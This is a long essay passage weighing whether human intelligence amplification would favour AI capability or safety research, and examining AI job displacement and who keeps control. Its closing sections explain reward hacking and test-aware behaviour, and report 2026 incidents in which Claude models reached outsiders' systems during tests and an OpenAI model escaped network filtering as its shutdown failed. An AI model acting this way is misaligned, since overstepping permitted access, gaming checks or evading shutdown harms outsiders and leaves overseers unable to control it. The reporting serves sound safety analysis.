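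He thought it would be very hard for safety researchers to keep the technology for themselves, unless the method carried something like a 10 per cent risk of cancer, which might deter everyone except the most dedicated. One reader suggested that MIRI pay for its employees to have more intelligent children and raise them to care about the problem.

Muehlhauser also considered whether amplification would make people more rational, so that more of them noticed the danger. He wasn't convinced, citing Stanovich's work and very intelligent people he knew whose views about AI he thought were foolish. He was more willing to accept Carl Shulman's argument that smarter designers would rely more on understanding their systems and less on raw computing power. That should make AI safer, but he expected the effect to be too small to change the outcome.

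He gave the most weight to the remaining consideration, that a powerful method of amplification would spread widely and speed up the whole economy. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth has a better chance.

*How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, says Muehlhauser's view rests largely on a claim of Yudkowsky's about economic growth. Yudkowsky had argued that growth supplies more computing power and more people working in parallel, and that unsafe AI gains more than safe AI from both. Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, replied that growth should have the opposite effect. When each person becomes more productive, one researcher can finish in a career what would otherwise have taken several people, which should favour work that is hard to divide.

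Grace's reply seems even stronger for amplification than for growth, because amplification improves individuals directly. The reply doesn't address the point about computing power, but amplification would noticeably increase the supply of chips only if it reached much of the workforce, and embryo selection for one child in a hundred wouldn't reach enough people. Muehlhauser's main consideration therefore applies to a method that most people can use, but hardly at all to one that produces a few thousand unusual researchers.

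One of Muehlhauser's readers argued that he should have asked how often a team that believes it has built a safe AI is right, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often than one with IQs of 150. His estimate of 50 to 150 years doesn't address this, because a team could spend a century on the problem and still wrongly believe it had solved it.

### Why safety may gain less from the same people

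Benson-Tilsen makes the most detailed case that capability research would benefit more than safety research from extra ability, although he doesn't fully believe it. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he points out that capability researchers have partly working systems to improve and can quickly tell whether a change has helped. They can try a new training method with many designs and datasets, so one idea leads to several more. Advances in chips, neuroscience and mathematics also tend to be more useful for building some kind of mind than for building a specifically safe one.

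He thinks safety researchers have less to work with because the most important problems appear only in AGI itself. They often make progress by discovering why a class of solutions can't work. He compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists have proved that several families of arguments can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know these results will probably spend years on an argument that can't work. If alignment is similar, each researcher has to learn many known obstacles before doing anything useful, and extra researchers will often repeat one another's work.

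He also thinks that safety research depends more on traits that IQ tests don't measure, such as patience, humility and the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. In the worked example, suppose a tenfold rise in technical ability multiplies progress in capability thinking by 10^0.75, or 5.6, but multiplies progress in safety by only 10^0.5, or 3.2, because the other traits stay the same. AGI then arrives after 5.9 years, and safety takes 9.5 years. With the full tenfold gain in both fields, safety would have taken three years. The exponents are invented, but a fairly small difference between them is enough to reverse the result.

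Safety research is hard to divide among people, but this is a better argument against hiring more researchers than against having abler ones. One exceptional researcher who understands all the known obstacles may be worth more than fifty who each understand a few. Benson-Tilsen accepts that safety research gains most from extremely able people and little from adding people who are only fairly able, while capability research can use both.

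Even a modest method such as embryo selection would help a field that needs people with IQs above 160 more, proportionally, than one that can use anybody above 130. A 7-point gain in average IQ would multiply the number of people above 160 about six and a half times but would not quite triple the number above 130. The comparison holds only if the bell curve is accurate that far out and if exceptional people are as willing as others to work on safety.

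Benson-Tilsen has another objection that would hold even if both fields gained equally. People building a safe AGI need nearly all the advances that careless builders need, as well as a solution to alignment. On the present course the careless builders finish first, and speeding everyone up equally would only make that happen sooner. By this argument, Bostrom's universal accelerator would neither help nor harm.

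### What abler people would choose to work on

All these comparisons assume that amplification gives both fields better researchers. But people choose their own jobs, and their choices could easily matter more than the nature of the problems. Suppose, in the first version of the worked example, that so many of the more able people went into capability research that thinking improved sixfold there but only twofold in safety. AGI would then arrive after 5.8 years, while safety would take 15.

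Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money preceded Bitcoin, doubts that they would choose well. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago, he wrote, one could suppose that these people had never thought about AI. He now thinks it more likely that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. If so, amplification would do little to improve strategic competence, which humanity most lacks, and might create harder strategic problems.

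Another reader disputed the figure of 11 million, which comes from applying an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 to the whole world. Test publishers set that scale using people in rich, healthy countries. With a world average of 90, a simple bell curve gives about 1 million. Wei Dai then asked AI models to redo the estimate country by country and got between about 6 and 7.5 million. Several of these inputs are unreliable. For some countries, the only scores may come from unrepresentative groups, such as people in the richest cities.

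His argument holds even with 1 million. A more serious weakness is that he doesn't compare these people with everyone else. Suppose that 2,000 people work full time on the danger from AI, and that 200 of them have IQs above 145. If 10 million people score that high, only one in 50,000 of them does this work, but among everyone else the figure is about one in 4.5 million. The high scorers would be about 90 times as likely as other people to work on the problem, even though nearly all of them ignored it.

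Those numbers are only illustrative, and part of the difference would arise because research jobs go to people who do well at university. A better comparison would be with the number of equally able people who build AI. If ten times as many of these people do capability research as safety research, adding more people like them would widen the absolute gap between the two groups, however their concern about AI compares with the public's.

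Wei Dai added that his view of amplification probably depends most on how strategically competent people would be after it. Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that strategic competence, like solving deep philosophical problems or helping a large group of people to think clearly, is a rare ability that requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ lets people with these traits do more, while people without them can partly compensate, though inefficiently, by being very clever and working very hard.

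If the unknown traits are independent of IQ, amplification would increase the number of people who have both the traits and a very high IQ. Suppose one person in a thousand has the traits. Of 10 million people with IQs above 145, 10,000 would have them, and if everyone gained 15 points, that number would rise to about 170,000. But the number of very able people without the traits would also rise seventeenfold, from just under 10 million to about 170 million, so the ratio would stay the same, as it would with a universal accelerator. The change would help only if safety needs some minimum number of exceptional people, or if careless work needs so few able people that more of them would add little to it.

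Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, answers many such objections in the same way. He argues that if society directs its ablest people towards building dangerous machines, that is a hard problem, and solving it will take more brainpower. This may be true, but it doesn't show that people would apply the extra brainpower to that problem before applying it to AI.

### Whether abler researchers would see the danger

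Amplification might also change what capability researchers do. tsvibt suggests that abstract dangers feel more real to people with more ability. Someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight is immediately frightened by the first thousand cases of a new disease. Most people would recoil from a needle that had just been in an HIV-positive patient, even though they can't see the virus, because they understand infection well enough. He expects sufficiently able researchers to feel the same way about AGI. Their warnings would also make it harder for others to continue, because researchers can't easily dismiss a large number of people who are plainly cleverer and better informed.

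He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, especially when their salaries depend on it, but he thinks self-deception gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in the summer of 2026, offers some evidence. Soon after it appeared, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately.

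So at least some of the field's most accomplished researchers do see a danger, which supports Benson-Tilsen. But they were still building AI when they signed. According to the letter, this is because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which nobody is willing to stop unilaterally.

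The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company would rather they all slowed down than all raced, but each does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. More intelligent executives would face the same choice, and might only see more clearly that racing is to their company's advantage. Greater ability could help if someone used it to change the choice, for example by inventing a reliable way to check that a rival has slowed down. The letter calls for tools of this kind.

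The letter doesn't show that the ablest researchers are the most worried. Nobody tested the signatories' intelligence, and most of their colleagues didn't sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes a count showing that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff signed, or about 4 per cent overall. The share was much higher among the best-known people, but the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed, and others may not have heard of the letter in time.

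Signing the letter also didn't require much agreement. The Decoder found that the signatories' published comments contradict one another. Some want to slow down soon, but the letter they signed is only a request for the ability to do so. Someone could sign it while believing AI is going well. Its warning is far milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the companies will kill everyone if they continue. If these researchers became more able, they might share that view and stop, or they might find better reasons to reject it.

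### Intelligence without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason to fear amplification, which is that methods that raise IQ might give people more power to develop dangerous technology without any more wisdom about whether to use it. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but would be a disaster with the strength alone. One of his readers considered this the best argument against amplification.

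The comparison assumes that wisdom stays the same. A more intelligent person can presumably learn more from other people's mistakes and foresee more of a decision's consequences, and parents and teachers would have some 20 years to teach judgement to children selected as embryos. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that people who have always been cleverer than those around them may become overconfident and stop listening to advice. Parents who are willing to try a controversial technology may also pass on a taste for risk, through their genes or their example.

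The reader wished for a "WQ" test that would measure wisdom as IQ tests measure intelligence. Without one, researchers can't build a genetic score for wisdom, because they would need test results from hundreds of thousands of people. Validating the test would also be slow. Reasoning problems have known answers, but whether someone decided wisely about a career, a war or a new technology may not be clear for decades.

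## Whether the resulting AI would displace less capable people

The worry's fifth premise is that if abler researchers did bring powerful AI sooner, it would displace less capable people. So far, nobody has shown that AI is putting less capable people as a group out of work. American payroll records show fewer jobs for people in their early twenties in occupations whose tasks AI can do, but many of those people are programmers and other graduates, who are probably abler than average. In the longer run, the premise is plausible if AI becomes a cheap and plentiful substitute for human workers in most kinds of work, though high ability might not protect people for long then either.

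### Jobs, earnings and political weight

Displacement can mean that people lose particular jobs, that they can no longer earn a living at any job, or that they lose political influence because nobody needs their work.

People often lose jobs, and most eventually find another. In the January 2026 essay that imagines a country of geniuses, Amodei notes that 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage today. People who left farming found other work because there were jobs in factories and later in offices.

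Healthy adults have never lost all earning power on a large scale. This would happen to anyone whose work was worth less than the cost of living in every job they could learn. Heavier taxes on the winners, which Amodei supports, could fund government payments to replace the lost income, but recipients would depend on whoever set the amount.

People who lose their economic role could lose political power too. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without its population. Workers can strike, and a government that wants revenue needs people to work. If machines did nearly all the work, a few very rich owners might decide policy. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since most don't work and politicians still compete for their votes. But their influence depends on elections, and a government that needed nobody's work would have less to lose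 by ignoring the results.

Amodei thinks this concentration of wealth has already begun. At its peak, John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2 per cent of the American economy, or about $600 billion in today's terms. In January, Amodei put Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion. Despite Rockefeller's wealth, the government broke up his oil company in 1911. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the American economy then needed millions of workers.

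### Amodei's argument about ability

Amodei begins with what usually happens when machines take over part of a job. If a machine does 90 per cent of the work, each person can concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent and produce ten times as much. Wages rise, and employment may rise too. This requires customers to want ten times as much of the product. If they want only three times as much, the trade needs 30 per cent of its former workers, and the others have to look for other work.

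He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern. One reason is the speed of change, since people need time to retrain. Another is that AI may enter finance, consulting and law all at once. Entry-level jobs in these fields require similar general abilities, so someone shut out of one field could normally try another. AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Finally, AI companies look for their models' weaknesses and train them away. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed that they always would. A task that only people can do today may therefore be automated within a few months.

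Amodei observes that AI tends to advance from lower to higher levels of ability within a field. His company's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and he sees the same starting to happen in other office work. Someone who loses a job because AI has mastered a specific skill can learn a different one, but someone of lower general ability might find that AI had already overtaken them in every field they tried. He fears that such people could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

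If AI improves quickly, however, extra ability only delays displacement. Suppose that in some field AI overtakes people at 20 IQ points a year, an invented rate, since nobody can measure AI's progress in IQ points. The seven points that embryo selection might add would then protect someone for about four months, and 30 points would protect them for a year and a half. Extra ability would give a child a lasting advantage over machines only if AI stopped improving just above the level of ordinary people.

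Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He accepts that it probably wasn't displacing jobs yet when he wrote his essay. His evidence that AI is becoming more capable comes mainly from programming, where a computer can often check the work, and he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is capable.

### Routine workers and geniuses

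Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, worked out mathematically how a manager would use a sudden supply of AI geniuses. In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and only the question in the middle has a known answer. Routine workers extrapolate from this answer, so their own answers become less reliable with distance. Geniuses work out each answer afresh, which takes more effort the further they are from what anyone knows. If d is the distance from the middle, the value of an answer is

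routine worker = 1 − d/q

genius = 1 − ηd²

Routine workers can't usefully answer questions further away than q. The Greek letter η (eta) measures how difficult original thinking is. AI geniuses follow the same formula as human ones, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that η is at least as high for AI, so AI geniuses are never better than human geniuses. The table uses q = 0.25, η = 2 for people and η = 4 for AI.

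| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce, so the manager gives them the questions where they add the most. With these numbers, those questions are at a distance of 0.25, the point at which routine workers give up. A genius would add little on a question at 0.05, because a routine worker's answer is nearly as good.

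Then AI geniuses become available in practically unlimited numbers. At first the firm leaves its routine workers in place because of contracts and habit. Human geniuses move to the most novel questions, since their lead over AI grows with a question's distance, from 0.125 at a distance of 0.25 to 0.5 at the greatest distance. AI takes the questions between those two groups, including many that nobody answered before.

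Later the manager reassigns everyone. AI gives better answers than routine workers at every distance those workers can handle, so they get no questions. This happens whenever AI's η is at most 1/q², which is 16 here. Original thinking could therefore be eight times as hard for AI as for human geniuses, and AI would still displace every routine worker. If AI were even less efficient, it would still take the easier questions, and routine workers would keep only the hardest ones within their reach.

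This result depends on several strong assumptions. The manager considers only the value of the answers, not wages or the cost of chips. If an AI answer cost 0.1 more than a routine worker's, routine workers would keep about a tenth of their questions, those closest to the known answer. If AI were cheaper, they would keep none. The range of questions is also fixed, so cheap answers never lead people to ask about something new. Routine workers never learn to do anything else. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they treat AI as an independent worker, although its most promising use may be as a tool for people.

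The supply of AI is still limited. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 32 million workers, less than a fifth of the American labour force.

Human geniuses keep their jobs in the model only because it assumes that AI never surpasses them. If AI's η fell below theirs, a manager who cared only about the value of the answers would have no reason to employ them either. This may be the model's least secure assumption, since AI systems have now proved theorems that the best specialists had failed to prove for years.

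### Displacement by enhanced people

In the same model, extra human geniuses would take over some routine work even without AI, but much less than AI would. With the numbers in the table, geniuses who can answer 10 per cent of all questions take about 5 per cent of the routine workers' questions, or about 11 per cent if the number of geniuses doubles. More than two thirds of the additional effort goes into questions that nobody could answer before.

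Enhanced people also differ from AI in ways that the model leaves out. They would be few at first, take two decades to grow up and have only one job at a time. They would expect to be paid at least as well as other people, and would spend the money on goods and services that other people provide.

Enhanced people could still displace others where the number of places is fixed. Soviet mathematicians pushed some Americans out of university posts in the 1990s, and enhanced applicants could do the same in medical schools or law firms. Less capable people who weren't competing for these places would lose little directly. Enhanced people therefore threaten some careers but probably not most people's ability to earn a living, unless they build an AI that threatens it.

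### Comparative advantage

The standard economic reply to fears of mass unemployment is that people can earn money by trading even with a partner who is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 summaries or check 100 insurance claims, while a person can write one summary or check one claim. The AI gives up ten summaries for each claim it checks, but the person gives up only one, so the person has what economists call a comparative advantage in checking claims. Total output rises if the person checks claims and the AI writes summaries.

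The argument guarantees some gain from trade but says nothing about whether a person could live on it. In this example, nobody would pay the person more for an hour's work than the AI would charge to check a single claim:

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of AI / how many times faster the AI is

If an hour of AI costs $5, a person's wage is at most 5 cents. If chips are so scarce that an hour of AI costs $5,000, the wage could be as high as $50. People's earning power therefore depends more on whether there is enough AI to do everything customers will pay for than on whether AI is better than they are.

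Amodei adds that if AI is thousands of times as productive as people, the trouble of dealing with a person may outweigh the value of the person's work. In the example, the AI checks a claim in 36 seconds, so hiring someone to do it wastes time if explaining the job and checking the result takes the AI 40 seconds. With an AI ten times faster, explaining and checking would have to take less than 3.6 seconds.

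The decline of farm horses shows that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and only about 3 million in 1960. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage over tractors at some task, but the work wasn't worth the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own machines, so those with savings might do well from AI even if their own work became worthless, though less capable people tend to have less saved.

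### Work that needs a person

Another reply is that people will move to physical work, or to work that customers prefer a human to do. Some of this shift is already visible. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks American payroll records, showed in July 2026 that employment of home health aides had grown most among 22- to 25-year-olds. Employment of software developers and customer-service representatives in the same age group had fallen noticeably.

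Amodei doubts that physical work will stay protected from automation for long, because machines already do much factory work and advanced AI could design and control better robots. He is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch. But he mentions people who find it easier to talk about their problems with AI than with a therapist, and says that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, preferred the bedside manner of his company's model to that of her care providers.

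One family's experience isn't strong evidence about what most patients want. People may also pay for a human because they value the human involvement itself, as they do when they watch a chess tournament even though programs could beat every player in it. But demand for such work is limited, and Amodei points out that it would have to employ nearly everyone.

Even if robots eventually do the work, how soon they can do it matters. A roofer working in 2026 might retire before a robot can work safely on an old roof, but an 18-year-old choosing a trade has to guess what robots will be able to do in 2070.

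### Tools and substitutes

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Their data covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the field. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most skilled gained little. In the first published version of the study, the average agent solved 14 per cent more problems an hour with the tool, and novices about a third more. Novices with the tool also began to write more like the best agents.

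The study is now dated, because its assistant used a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which found signs that AI assistance can disrupt the work of the best agents. Both results contradict the idea that AI always helps the most capable people more than others, but they concern agents who kept their jobs and used AI as a tool.

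AI that makes less capable workers more productive can also put some of them out of work. In a hypothetical call centre that receives 600 questions an hour, 100 experts each answer three an hour and 150 novices each answer two. If AI suggestions raise each novice's output to 2.7 questions an hour, experts are only 11 per cent faster than novices instead of 50 per cent, but the centre needs 39 fewer novices unless more customers call.

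Next, a better AI answers 70 per cent of the questions by itself and leaves 180 hard ones an hour. Experts can each answer 2.5 of these an hour, so 72 experts are enough. The centre no longer needs the novices, who benefited most from the earlier version. The novices haven't changed, but the AI now answers the easy questions they were good at, which it previously helped them answer.

Real customer service may be moving in this direction. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's analysis of payroll data shows employment falling for customer-service representatives up to the age of 30 and rising for older ones. A few years earlier, AI had helped novices the most in this sort of job. The payroll data can't show that AI caused the change in employment.

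### What payroll records show

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that job prospects were worsening for young people in occupations exposed to AI. Their latest update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), uses records from ADP, a company that handles pay for many American employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The economists divided occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could affect.

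From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as much as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

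Employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold roughly 7 per cent of the jobs. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall in their employment, it would have removed less than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Their employment has fallen most in occupations where users of Anthropic's model Claude tend to hand over whole tasks. Employment is flat or rising, especially for older workers, in occupations where users tend to work through tasks with Claude. Base pay has hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks but complements the kind they pick up through practice.

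These comparisons are by age and experience, not ability. Comparing workers by education tests Amodei's claim slightly better. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30, so experience may give less protection to people without degrees. But a degree is only a rough guide to ability, and the pattern could have other causes.

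### Other explanations for the gap

Education also makes the main result less certain. In the part of the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the difference halved to 9 points. The adjustment may remove the effect of something else that has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what universities teach.

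Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 percentage points in a national survey and 13 in ADP's payroll data. Large firms make up a greater share of ADP's customers than of all firms in the economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also concede in a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

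The critics' main argument is about timing. Using monthly unemployment-insurance claims for 22 broad occupational groups, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off. The risk closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they took that rate into account, whether a month fell before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. They also found that graduates whose courses had covered more material that language models can handle found their first jobs sooner after ChatGPT's release.

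The two sets of results partly measure different things. People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the claims would miss much of a fall in hiring, which is where the payroll study finds the change. In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had replied to the argument about interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, saying that rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap has also kept growing since rates peaked in 2023. They conceded that, with their fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part.

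Young people's employment in jobs exposed to generative AI has had similar relative declines before. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public employment data to compare the recent period with the recessions of 2001 and 2008. It calculates how far young people's employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. The resulting decline is about 16 per cent for the recent period, compared with about 15 per cent after 2001 and about 18 per cent after 2008. No AI system could have done the work in those two earlier periods.

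This shows that the pattern can occur without AI, but in the earlier recessions exposed industries also cut jobs for older workers, while recently those jobs have held steady or grown. Meng and Chen also found that the recent gap is unusually large for a period without a recession. The result is less clear in their second data source, which shows a relative decline of 12 per cent by one method but only about 2 per cent by another.

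Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Danish studies summarised by Frank and colleagues found that nearly everyone uses chatbots in workplaces that support them, with no measurable effect on earnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. It also cites evidence on freelancers, who have no contracts to protect them. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Demand for work such as writing and translation later fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

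AI probably explains some of young workers' recent losses, because the losses are greatest where people use it to automate tasks and have continued after other pressures eased. It could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the gap. None of these studies measured anyone's ability, so they provide little evidence on whether AI displaces less capable people.

### Productivity and the labour share

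If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the economy should produce much more per hour of human work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.4 per cent. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

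The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, much less than productivity.

Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income came before AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the share as 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and 53.7 per cent in early 2026. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. He doesn't think 50 per cent is a floor for the labour share, and says that big firms usually capture the first gains from a new technology.

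The labour share is a poor measure of what happens to less capable people, because it counts a surgeon's salary and a cleaner's wages alike. It could stay the same while money moved from cleaners to surgeons. It could also fall without harming low-paid workers, if AI replaced surgeons but not cleaners.

### Whether ability protects people

Amodei's ladder suggests that the least able would lose their work first and mathematicians last. AI has not followed that order across occupations. It has proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and solved other famous open problems in mathematics, but people still change the sheets in hospitals and repair leaking roofs. A cleaner can move around an unfamiliar room, recognise a glass under a towel and pick it up without breaking it. Evolution refined these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, but few people think of them as intelligence because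 nearly everyone has them.

The order in which AI displaces workers seems to depend more on how easily a company can train AI for the work than on how capable the workers are. A computer can check a proof or a program millions of times a day at little cost, while a robot has to practise cleaning in a real room or a good simulation of one. Office jobs also leave plenty of written records for AI to learn from.

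Amodei's ladder may still describe what happens within an occupation. Weaker programmers probably lose work before stronger ones, even if programmers as a group lose work before plumbers. A plumber with an IQ of 95 could then keep his job longer than a programmer with an IQ of 120. The evidence on young workers fits this fairly well, since software developers are in the most exposed group and home health aides are in the least exposed ones.

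Manual workers might suffer indirectly, however. A programmer who loses her job can retrain as an electrician, but an electrician may not be able to become a programmer. If 20 former office workers join a town's 100 electricians and there is no more wiring to do than before, each electrician gets a sixth less work, or they all have to charge less. AI would then have lowered the pay of people whose jobs it can't do, and the least adaptable electricians would have the most trouble finding other work.

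## Who would remain in control

The last premise of the worry is that nobody is able to prevent the rest. This depends on whether developers can control their AI, whether society can control developers, and whether less capable people can control more capable ones. The clearest evidence of trouble concerns developers and their AI, since companies reported several cases in 2026 of models taking unauthorised actions outside their tests. Society's control over developers is patchy and depends heavily on what the companies agree to disclose. Whether ordinary people could control enhanced ones is still hypothetical, because there are no enhanced adults.

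| Control that fails | Who decides instead | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers over AI | The AI | Everybody, including the developers |
| Society over developers | Company owners, or officials who control the companies | Everyone else, however able |
| Less capable people over more capable ones | Enhanced people | People without the enhancement |

The worry is that clever people will prosper while others are pushed aside. That can't happen if developers lose control of a superintelligence, because an IQ of 160 would then protect nobody. It could happen if developers keep control of their AI and nobody else can control the developers. A perfectly obedient AI might make this more likely, since past rulers depended on soldiers and clerks, who could refuse orders. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not settle whose orders the AI follows.

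### Why builders may not be able to direct what they build

Developers create a modern AI model by choosing a way of scoring its output, then running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the scores are high. Suppose a model gets a high score whenever a checking program reports that its code works. A model that tries to write working code and one that tries to make the checker report success will score equally well unless the developer includes cases in which the two aims conflict. A cleverer developer will think of more such cases but probably not all of them, so training could still produce a model with an aim the developer didn't intend.

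Tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will misbehave in about 100 of them. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

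Enhanced developers would be better at noticing such problems, but they could also build more capable systems, which would be harder to check. The dim senders in "That Alien Message" can run a simulation of Earth but still lose control of the people inside it.

### Escapes and pauses in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

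In four other cases, Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems without permission during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which turned up nothing else as serious. Anthropic had little choice but to use its own AI for this review, because one person reading those 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would need more than 400 working years.

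On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and gained limited internet access. Its shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that month, cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

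OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before its own staff may use it and again before release.

These measures should make another escape like September's less likely. But they work by confining a model, which gets harder once customers want it to send email and run programs on their computers. OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour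 of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" previously, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the way it had trained the models.

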